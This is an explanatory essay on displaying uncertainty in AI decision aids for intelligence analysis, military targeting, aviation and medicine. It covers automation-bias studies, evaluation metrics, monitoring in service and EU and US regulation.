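Intelligence analysts read far more than they can check, and a language model can condense hundreds of reports into a page. But the summary adds a source of error to those already in the reports. Suppose an informant's claim that a unit has moved has a 70% chance of being true, and the model reports such claims accurately 95% of the time. If the two are independent and a distorted claim is always false, the sentence in the summary has a 66.5% chance of being true. Most of the uncertainty comes from the informant, so a display that showed only the model's 95% would be badly misleading.

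The model can also remove a caveat from the original. A report that a unit "may have moved, according to one source" can become "the unit has moved". The analyst sees a fluent sentence and has no reason to check the original.

In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration Through Visualization*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues developed and evaluated eight visual conventions for marking uncertainty in a language model's summary. They also specified a system in which three virtual agents help the analyst check the summary. They then built four prototypes around an analysis scenario, one interactive and three as videos. They describe the project as exploratory, and it offers designs to test rather than evidence that analysts reach better conclusions with them.

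Agents that check a summary may share the mistakes of the model that wrote it, just as a model that answers the same question 50 times can be wrong every time. An analyst therefore needs a way to check the summary without relying on another model. Each sentence could link to the passages it came from, with the date, the type of source and any doubt in the source's own words. The display could then mark as uncertain only the sentences that have no supporting passage or are more definite than the passage they cite.

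### Time pressure and a second task

Software that finds targets faster leaves people less time to examine each one, unless the number of reviewers also grows. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, illustrates this with a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. One person reviewing those 50 targets over ten hours would have 12 minutes for each. Armies may also use the software to reduce staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

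A confidence display could help the reviewer divide the ten hours. If 40 of the 50 targets have high confidence, the reviewer could spend 5 minutes on each of those and 40 minutes on each of the other ten. But the reviewer would then spend the least time on the system's confident mistakes, including any that the enemy has deliberately caused. The reviewer should also examine a random few of the high-confidence targets at full length, to find out how often the system is wrong about them.

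People in a hurry may avoid an option because it is uncertain. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) asked people to choose helicopter landing sites in the mountains. Colours on the maps showed how steep the ground was, and on some maps dots marked areas where the data were uncertain. Neither the dots nor a time limit affected how often people chose a correct site. But when two sites were equally good answers, people tended to avoid the uncertain one, even though the other site did worse on distance, an equally important criterion.

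The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. For a rescue crew, avoiding a site because its data are poor could mean a longer walk to an injured climber. Avoiding it might be sensible if landing on a steep slope would wreck the helicopter, so a designer should show how much the uncertainty matters. A pilot can see from "Slope 5% to 9%, limit 14%" that the site is safe throughout the range, whereas a pattern of dots shows only that something is unknown.

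Soldiers and pilots often have to do two tasks at once. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), an earlier version of the camouflage experiment, 40 soldiers judged an approaching figure while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. The headset marked the figure with a box or a soft glow, or left it unmarked. It also marked some civilians by mistake, and it did not display any uncertainty. The kind of mark had little effect on how well soldiers did either task, although they liked the glow less.

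Haste seems to have affected accuracy much more than the design of the display did. In the earlier version of the experiment, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average and misjudged 6.6% of figures in pure camouflage. Gardony and colleagues then added points and a small chance that the figure would shoot first. The average time fell to 3.3 seconds, and soldiers misjudged about 27% of such figures. The second task was also harder in the later version, so haste may not explain the whole increase. But no label in either experiment improved accuracy by close to 20 percentage points, and a commander who can give soldiers a few more seconds may help them more than a better display would.

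According to Chung and Wark, uncertainty slowed decisions by inexperienced users but not by experienced ones. Displays of uncertainty improved decisions on fairly easy tasks but not on hard ones. A display that helps students with a simple exercise may therefore not help officers with a difficult choice.

### Alerts with more than two levels

A cockpit alarm normally has two states, on and off. A graded alert, also called a likelihood alarm, has at least one more, so it can signal a possible danger as well as a probable one. In theory, this helps a busy pilot decide whether to stop what they are doing.

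Wickens and Colcombe tested two-level and three-level alerts with student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. In the first experiment, 12 students used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a task that resembled flying, while a small display in the corner showed other aircraft. They had to spot any aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. A new one appeared every ten seconds, and the alert was correct about 75% of the time. The two-level alert turned the display's border red or said "conflict". The three-level alert also had an amber border, or the word "traffic", for close cases.

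Overall, the third level did not change how quickly the students responded. It helped when the cursor was easy to control and slowed them down when the cursor was unstable. A pilot who sees an amber alert has to look and judge, and one who is struggling to control the aircraft may have no attention to spare for that. But in an earlier study, Sorkin and colleagues found that graded alerts helped people respond when the tracking task was hard, so the effect of workload remains uncertain.

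The alert may also have failed to help because the extra level carried so little information. The counts that Wickens and Colcombe report show how often each signal meant a real conflict:

| Signal | Two-level alert | Three-level alert |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 36 of 46 (78%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Amber | Not used | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| None | 10 of 34 (29%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |

Adding an amber alert made red alerts only slightly more reliable and the absence of an alert no more reliable. Amber meant about an even chance of a conflict, but more than half of all the aircraft were conflicts anyway, so a pilot who saw amber knew little more than one with no alerting system. Before adding a level, a designer should check that it separates cases well enough to justify a different response. For example, if red meant a conflict 95% of the time, the pilot could turn at once on red and check first on amber.

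The alarm's threshold may matter more than the number of levels. A lower threshold misses fewer conflicts but causes more false alarms. In a second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe used an alert with about four false alarms for every miss, instead of equal numbers of each. The students complied with the alerts less, but they detected conflicts more accurately and controlled the cursor better. One likely reason is that they could trust the display when it was silent and didn't have to keep checking it.

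This does not justify unlimited false alarms. Conflicts are much rarer in real flight than in the experiment, so a far larger share of the same alert's warnings would be false. In the second experiment, the two-level alert detected 42 of 46 conflicts and sounded for 16 of 34 harmless aircraft. If one aircraft in 100 were a conflict, an alert with those rates would sound for about 51 harmless aircraft for every conflict it detected, and pilots would soon learn to ignore it.

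### Whether military operators follow the machine

Experiments with military personnel give mixed support to a common fear among critics of military AI that officers will approve whatever the software suggests. *What is Human in Judgment?* found that West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. The study had 236 cadets and 702 members of the public from nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to check the shapes of the wings and tail. They then saw advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

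In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so the risk from each piece of wrong advice was higher. After adjusting for differences such as skill at the task and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated this risk at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The groups may still have differed in other ways, partly because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

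Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets were more likely than the public to judge the AI by its own confidence indicators. The indicator was a description of the adviser, not a score for each answer. A "high confidence" adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", while a "low confidence" one was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the high-confidence adviser and 4.6% with the low-confidence one. The public's rates were nearly the same for both, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

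Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it gave the cadets no advantage here because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. The well-tested adviser was therefore no more accurate than the other. The result shows that a short statement about testing can influence trained people, but not that they would make good use of a confidence figure that changed from case to case. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

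The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-reliance much more common than over-reliance, but this figure is probably too high. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, yet its 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easy rounds in which cadets had any AI advice. So the 45% seems to include many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

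Rejecting a correct system can still be disastrous. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study, also found distrust. It used a replica of a real Israeli targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when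 the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The extra detail may not have improved decisions. An explanation may help if the software's recommendations are good, because people who distrust it will reject some they should accept. If the recommendations are poor, the same explanation may lead people to approve strikes they would otherwise have refused. Overall approval rates can't distinguish these cases. To do that, researchers would have to include targets known to be wrong and count how many of those participants approved with each display.

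People may also ignore the software entirely. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that observed people making lethal decisions in realistic simulations, rather than surveying them. The results suggest that users sometimes give no weight to a decision aid's data. If that happens with a confidence display, improving its visual design won't help until the designer finds out why users ignore it.

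Some decisions about confidence are not the operator's to make. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to review targets suggested by Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. *What is Human in Judgment?* says those reports are probably wrong and attributes the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If a commander sets a low confidence threshold, an operator can follow the rules and still approve many wrong targets. The screen should therefore show the current threshold, who set it, and the expected error rate.

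### Deception, untested conditions and old intelligence

A military classifier that identifies objects by appearance can show too much confidence when the enemy uses decoys. Suppose a display labels an object "missile launcher, 95%", and such labels were correct 95% of the time in tests without decoys. The enemy then puts out inflatable launchers that look the same from above. If half of the objects that look like launchers are decoys, the chance that this one is real falls to 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. The display still shows 95% because the model has no information about the decoys.

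Better calibration on old images can't fix this, because the missing number is the share of decoys, which depends on what the enemy is doing that week. The label should include only what the model can estimate, such as "looks like a launcher: 95%". Intelligence staff could add a separate line, such as "decoys reported in this area". A second sensor can also help if the enemy would find it hard to fool both. For example, a thermal camera might show that the object has no warm engine.

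An enemy can exploit commanders' doubt as well as their confidence. If commanders avoid places their maps mark as uncertain, as people did with the landing sites, the enemy may be able to keep them away from an area by jamming the sensors that cover it.

A similar problem can arise unintentionally when conditions differ from those of the tests. Gardony and colleagues note that current target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing environments that their training data don't fully represent, a form of dataset shift. The display can compare present conditions with those of the tests, for example "Tested in daylight and desert. Now: dusk, snow." This requires only a record of the tests, not an estimate of uncertainty. The cadets' response to the description of their adviser suggests that trained users may take notice of such a message.

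A system can correctly match a building to a target list even when the list's information about that building is out of date. Suppose that 3% of the buildings on a list change their use each year. After ten years, about 74% would still have their original use (0.97¹⁰). If a model assigns a 99% probability to having found the listed building, the chance that the building still has its listed use is then only about 73%. A display should show the date when someone last confirmed the building's use, which may be much earlier than the date of the latest photograph.

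### The strike on the school in Minab

Press reports about the strike on the girls' school in Minab blamed both this kind of intelligence and over-reliance on AI. CNN's sources said senior officials had bypassed alerts about the age of the data.

The companies involved have said much less. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

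The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders can't establish what the reviewers saw on their screens, whether a confidence figure appeared beside the target, or who decided to go ahead. Minab therefore can't be cited as proof that a confidence display failed, or that a better one would have saved the school.

If CNN's account is right, though, a clearer alert would not have been enough. The system could instead block a target from being passed on if nobody has confirmed within a set period what it is used for. An officer could override the block only by recording their name and reason, but an officer in a hurry could still do so.

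Staff also have to clear such a block. If 5% of 1,000 targets in a day were out of date, they would have 50 to check. At 20 minutes each, that is about 17 hours of work, or two or three extra analysts for the day, assuming recent images already exist.

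## Testing the display with operators and checking it in service

Officers may override a block on outdated targets out of habit, and doctors may ignore "Consider CT", which would make these features useless. To find out whether this happens, designers have to watch operators use the display on cases with known answers, then keep checking once it is in daily use.

### Why trust, preference and accuracy can mislead

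Asking operators whether they trust a system is easy, but their answers may not match what they do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators on a simulator that gave them four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could hand any task to automation, which was 70% reliable in half of the trials and 90% reliable in the rest. They filled out trust questionnaires before the first trial and after every trial. Neither the initial answers nor the later ones predicted how much the aviators used the automation, and they used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%.

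The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest link between trust and use. It also didn't test a confidence display, and it measured how long the automation was on, not whether it was doing the task well at the time. Still, the study is a good reason to record what operators do as well as what they say.

Preferences have the same weakness, as the photograph-labelling experiment showed. But operators may refuse to use a display they hate, so their opinions are still worth having.

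Accuracy does measure decisions, but it counts every mistake equally. Suppose that operators judge the same 1,000 cases with two displays:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 6 |
| False alarms | 100 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 80.4% |
| Loss if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms | 300 | 310 |
| Loss if a miss is as bad as 40 false alarms | 500 | 430 |

Display A is much more accurate, but the losses are nearly equal at a ratio of 20, and B is better at 40. B produces four fewer misses and 90 more false alarms than A, so B is better whenever a miss is more than 22.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital should use the ratio it chose when setting its decision threshold, and should commit to that ratio before seeing the results. Otherwise, staff could pick whichever ratio favours the display they like.

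The loss figures also depend on very few misses. If the test were repeated with new cases, chance alone could easily change the misses from 10 and 6 to 7 and 8. Testers can reduce this problem by including more cases in which the condition is present, then scaling the results back to the rate at which it occurs in practice.

Scoring people by how many mistakes they make also penalises them for bad luck. A patient's skin may show signs that usually mean melanoma when the true diagnosis is psoriasis. Hullman and colleagues argue that a doctor who concludes that melanoma is more likely has reasoned well from the available information, and that marking the answer wrong ignores this. Such luck averages out over thousands of cases, but it can change the result of a test with only 20.

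### Better judgement or just more caution

Display B might have helped operators tell sick patients from healthy ones, or it might only have made them readier to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates the two. It calls the ability to tell cases apart sensitivity, or d′, and the readiness to say "yes" response bias, or c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

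Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better judgement. Operators lean towards "yes" when c is negative and towards "no" when it is positive.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients have the condition. With display A, operators catch 40 of the 50 (80%) and raise false alarms on 100 of the other 950 (10.5%). With display B, they catch 44 (88%) and raise false alarms on 190 (20%). Sensitivity is practically the same, at 2.09 with A and 2.02 with B, but bias changes from 0.21 to −0.17.

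So B made operators more cautious about missing the condition, but no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A hospital that wants fewer misses could probably get a similar result by keeping A and telling doctors to act at a lower estimated risk of the condition. The comparison is approximate because the formulas assume that the evidence for sick and healthy patients follows two bell curves of equal width.

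Researchers also need to know whether operators follow the system at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that a study which measures only agreement with the AI will count any rise in agreement as better reliance. It is more useful to record the operator's first answer, the system's answer and the final answer. Suppose that a doctor does this for 200 X-rays, each with two possible answers:

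| Doctor's first answer | Software's answer | X-rays | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The doctor reads 160 of the 200 X-rays correctly alone and 173 with the software's advice. The software alone gets 170. The usual over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the doctor ends up following, which is 21 of 30, or 70%. But the doctor was already wrong on ten of those 30 X-rays. On the other 20, the software's wrong advice caused a mistake 11 times, or 55%.

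The choice of denominator matters even more for under-reliance. The doctor rejected 6 of the software's 170 right answers, or 3.5%. But a right answer could have helped on only 30 of the X-rays, and the doctor rejected it on 6 of those, or 20%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes both ways of counting. Since the rates can differ this much, a report on a display should give the counts in the table as well as the percentages.

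The comparison should also include time. If display B takes 20 seconds longer per case, it adds more than five and a half hours over 1,000 cases, not counting the time spent on the extra false alarms.

### Comparing operators with an ideal user

A disappointing result can mean that people misused the display, or that the display could not have helped anyone much. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates these explanations by considering how an ideal user, who always makes the best possible use of the display, would score in the same experiment. That score is the highest anyone could expect to achieve with the display.

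The software and the doctor disagreed on 50 of the 200 X-rays. The software was right on 30 of these and the doctor on 20, so without a confidence display the best policy is always to follow the software, which gives 30 right answers. Suppose the display marks 30 of the software's 50 answers "high confidence", of which 26 are right, and 20 "low confidence", of which 4 are right and the doctor is right on the other 16. An ideal user follows the software when confidence is high and keeps the doctor's answer when it is low, which gives 26 + 16 = 42 right answers, compared with the 33 the real doctor got.

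The display could therefore have added 12 right answers but added only 3. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the remaining 9 into two kinds of loss. The doctor followed the software on 35 of the 50 X-rays, while the ideal user would have followed it on 30. If the doctor had chosen the best 35 (all 30 with high confidence and any 5 of the others), about 39 answers would have been right. The doctor therefore lost 3 right answers by following the software too often, which the framework calls reliance loss. The other 6 are discrimination loss, because the doctor followed the software on the wrong X-rays.

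Telling doctors to rely less on the software might recover some of the loss of 3, but only a clearer display or better training will recover the loss of 6. A real doctor could also beat this benchmark, since the imaginary user knows nothing about the patient except the two answers and the confidence label.

Wu and colleagues also use the ideal user to distinguish people who misread a display from people who read it correctly and then choose badly. A researcher can tell the two groups apart by asking them for both a probability and an action. If a radiologist reads "6%" correctly and still sends the woman home, redrawing the number won't help, because the radiologist needs to know that the threshold is 4.8%.

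Researchers can calculate the ideal user's score before recruiting anyone, which may save them a wasted experiment. Here the display could add at most 12 right answers in 200, or 6 percentage points. If it could add at most 1 point, researchers would need more than 18,000 independent readings with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, even if readers used the display perfectly.

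### Setting up the test

A good test has at least three conditions: operators working without the system, with its answer alone, and with both its answer and the confidence display. Several of the experiments described earlier lacked the answer-only condition, so they could not show whether the confidence figure or the answer itself helped people. Each operator can work in all three conditions, in random order, as long as nobody sees the same case again while they still remember it.

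The test also needs enough cases in which the system is confidently wrong. If 120 of 200 cases have about 95% confidence, only about six of those answers will be wrong, and the result will depend on the details of those six. The researchers can add more confident errors, but operators who see many of them will become warier than they would be at work. One solution is to give some operators a realistic mix of cases and others a mix with extra confident errors. If operators in the second group accept 40% of the confident errors, and the system makes 30 such errors per 1,000 cases in service, the hospital should expect at least 12 accepted errors per 1,000 cases, because operators at work will be less wary.

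The operators in the test should be people who will use the display, and they should have their normal workload. A radiologist should have a full list of images to read and a telephone that rings, and a soldier should have a second task. In the camouflage experiments, haste seemed to affect accuracy far more than any label did, so an unhurried test could make a display look safer than it is.

A short test can miss what operators learn with practice. People in Li and Steyvers's experiment needed most of 50 trials to adjust to an overconfident AI, so a ten-case test would have measured their performance when it was worst. Researchers should report early and late trials separately, and tell operators the right answers only as often as they would learn them on the job. For military displays, researchers can run an exercise with vehicles whose identity they know, which gives them right answers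 that are seldom available on a battlefield.

### How far results carry over

Hospitals and armies can't test every possible design on their own staff, so they must rely on experiments on other people, often online volunteers. Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, criticises two common ways of generalising from such research. Some researchers assume that a chart people read accurately in one task will help with any decision that needs the same reading. Others describe one workplace in great detail and leave readers to guess which details matter elsewhere.

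Kale proposes comparing the decisions themselves: what people don't know, what they can do, how good or bad each result is, and how the people involved affect one another. The bus-stop experiment by Fernandes and colleagues shows how this works. A hospital might want to use its dotplots for a medic who is waiting for a rescue helicopter:

| | Catching a bus | Meeting a helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Arrival time | Arrival time |
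| What the person chooses | When to be at the stop | When to move the patient |
| Cost of being early | A few minutes of waiting | A patient lying in the open |
| Cost of being late | Waiting for the next bus | A delayed evacuation, with the crew exposed |
| Who else is deciding | Nobody | The pilot, and perhaps a commander |
| Feedback | After every choice | After each evacuation |

The medic will probably be able to count the dots as well as the bus passengers did. It is much less certain that the medic will choose a good time, because the consequences are different and the pilot may also change plans. This fits the earlier finding that grid operators read forecasts much as the public did but tolerated far less risk. Kale goes further, arguing that reading and choosing can't be cleanly separated, because the consequences determine which part of a chart a person needs to read.

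Experiments with experts often fail to make clear how serious each kind of mistake is. Kale gives the example of a study in which people labelled medical images for cancer diagnosis without being told this. Experts may then fall back on their usual habits, and the researchers can't tell whether the display or the habit produced the result. Kale therefore recommends finding out what matters to the people affected before designing the chart. Fernandes and colleagues, for example, surveyed bus passengers about their preferences and used the answers to set the payments in their experiment.

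Many experiments also leave out the option of doing nothing, even though it can be the wise choice when information is poor. A test that makes soldiers choose between "friend" and "enemy" can't show whether a display would help them hold fire and keep watching.

Kale notes that people who can't see the underlying data are easier to mislead when the provider's goals differ from theirs. A hospital that buys a display based on the vendor's own test should therefore ask for the case-by-case results. Kale's paper presents an argument without an experiment, so it can identify differences that might matter but can't establish how much each one does.

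Testing one idea in two professions is a more direct way to learn what carries over between them. The University of Waterloo's *Exploring Human-Artificial Intelligence Integration in Safety-Critical Domains* describes a study with radiologists who check X-rays for cancer and members of the Royal Canadian Navy and allied navies who look for mines in sonar images. The researchers want to show these experts how confident the AI is and how well its training images represent the case in front of them. They are using Ecological Interface Design, an approach that tries to make a system's workings and limits visible so that people can reason about unfamiliar situations.

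Radiologists and mine hunters both search grainy images for something rare, and a miss can kill. The researchers expect the extra information to improve decisions, but they have not announced results. If it helps radiologists but not mine hunters, the differences between the jobs should help explain why. Success with both groups would be stronger evidence that it can help a third profession than more experiments with volunteers would be.

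### Checking the display in service

A display that passed its test can fail later because the patients, the equipment or the enemy has changed. The basic check is to keep comparing confidence with results on local cases. Suppose a department learns the true answer each month for 200 X-rays on which the software was 90% confident. About 180 of the software's answers should be right, and chance will typically move the count by about 4. An alarm set to go off at 167 or fewer right answers will seldom go off by chance.

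This alarm would have about a 90% chance of going off in the first month if accuracy fell to 80%, but would go off in only about one month in 12 if accuracy fell to 87%. The department should therefore also keep a running total. Over a year and 2,400 X-rays, accuracy of 87% would produce about 72 fewer right answers than expected, nearly five times the typical effect of chance. The department should also check important groups and risks near the decision threshold separately.

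These counts require knowing whether each patient had the condition, which is often unclear for patients who went home without a scan. The department can look for patients who came back, and have a second radiologist read a random sample of the X-rays that the software didn't flag. Treatment can also make a correct forecast look too high, as when software gives a patient a 60% risk of sepsis and doctors prevent it with antibiotics. If the team then lowers the figures, doctors could stop giving a treatment that works.

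The department can spot some problems without knowing the true answers. It can track how many X-rays come from each machine, how many answers fall into each confidence level, how often the software abstains and how often doctors overrule it. If doctors used to overrule 5% of answers and now overrule 15%, someone should find out why. The software may have become worse, or a new group of doctors may distrust it. Even when these figures are steady, the department still needs to check the software's answers against the true ones.

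Military units will often have to create their own checks. A unit can regularly run the system on its own vehicles and decoys at known positions. This can reveal a damaged sensor or a bad software update, but it won't show how the system handles a new enemy trick.

An update can lead operators to make mistakes even when it improves the model. Suppose an old model was right on only 70% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence, and operators learned to discount them. If a new model is right on 90% of such answers, operators who keep discounting them will reject good advice. Before switching, the hospital should run both models on the same past cases and pick out the answers that changed, especially those that went from right to wrong. Operators can then practise on some of those cases and learn the correct answers. The screen should also show the date of the last update, so that someone back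 from leave knows the confidence figures may mean something different.

The people responsible should decide in advance what would make them withdraw the display. Reasonable grounds include:

- Calibration near the decision threshold is off by more than an agreed amount, for all cases or for an important group.
- Operators make costlier decisions with the confidence figure than with the system's answer alone.
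- The developer has changed the model and nobody has tested the new version locally.
- Nobody has been able to check the figures against real results for longer than an agreed period.

They also have to decide what replaces it. If the hospital removes only the confidence figure, doctors will still see the answers, but with no indication of how uncertain they are. When the figure has failed because the model is making more mistakes, it is safer to switch off the answers too.

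### What the rules require, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires a company that supplies a "high-risk" system to provide instructions for using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the system's accuracy, how the company measured it and what circumstances could change it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and explain how to interpret the output. Under the human oversight rules on the Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system.

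Neither article requires the screen to show a confidence figure, or requires such a figure to be calibrated. A supplier could show a badly calibrated "87%" and argue that a paragraph in the manual explains it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act treats automation bias as too much trust in the output. The Act's list does not include the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so does too little about how design and working conditions cause the bias.

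Hospitals and other users have duties too, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. Suspending use will be much easier for a hospital that has already agreed on its grounds for withdrawing the system.

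None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them:

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, which at present include medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
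| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The third row gives suppliers a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid changing the design. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development.

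Medical devices may escape most of these requirements. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that a proposal would move them to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply unless the Commission adds them. The proposal is part of a wider simplification of medical device rules, which the European Parliament will vote on in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). A company designing a display for 2028 therefore can't yet be sure which rules will apply to the display.

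The US Food and Drug Administration publishes guidance that is not legally binding. Its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommended that developers report performance for relevant groups of patients, describe what users will see, and plan how to monitor the device after release. Separate guidance from December 2024 lets developers seek advance approval for specified changes to a model if they submit a plan that explains how they will test those changes. The agency revises its guidance, so developers should check for newer versions.

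Military systems are largely outside these rules. The European Commission says that the AI Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main US policy on human judgement has been Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. That version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate. The directive covers weapon systems, and it is less clear how far it applies to separate software that only suggests targets.
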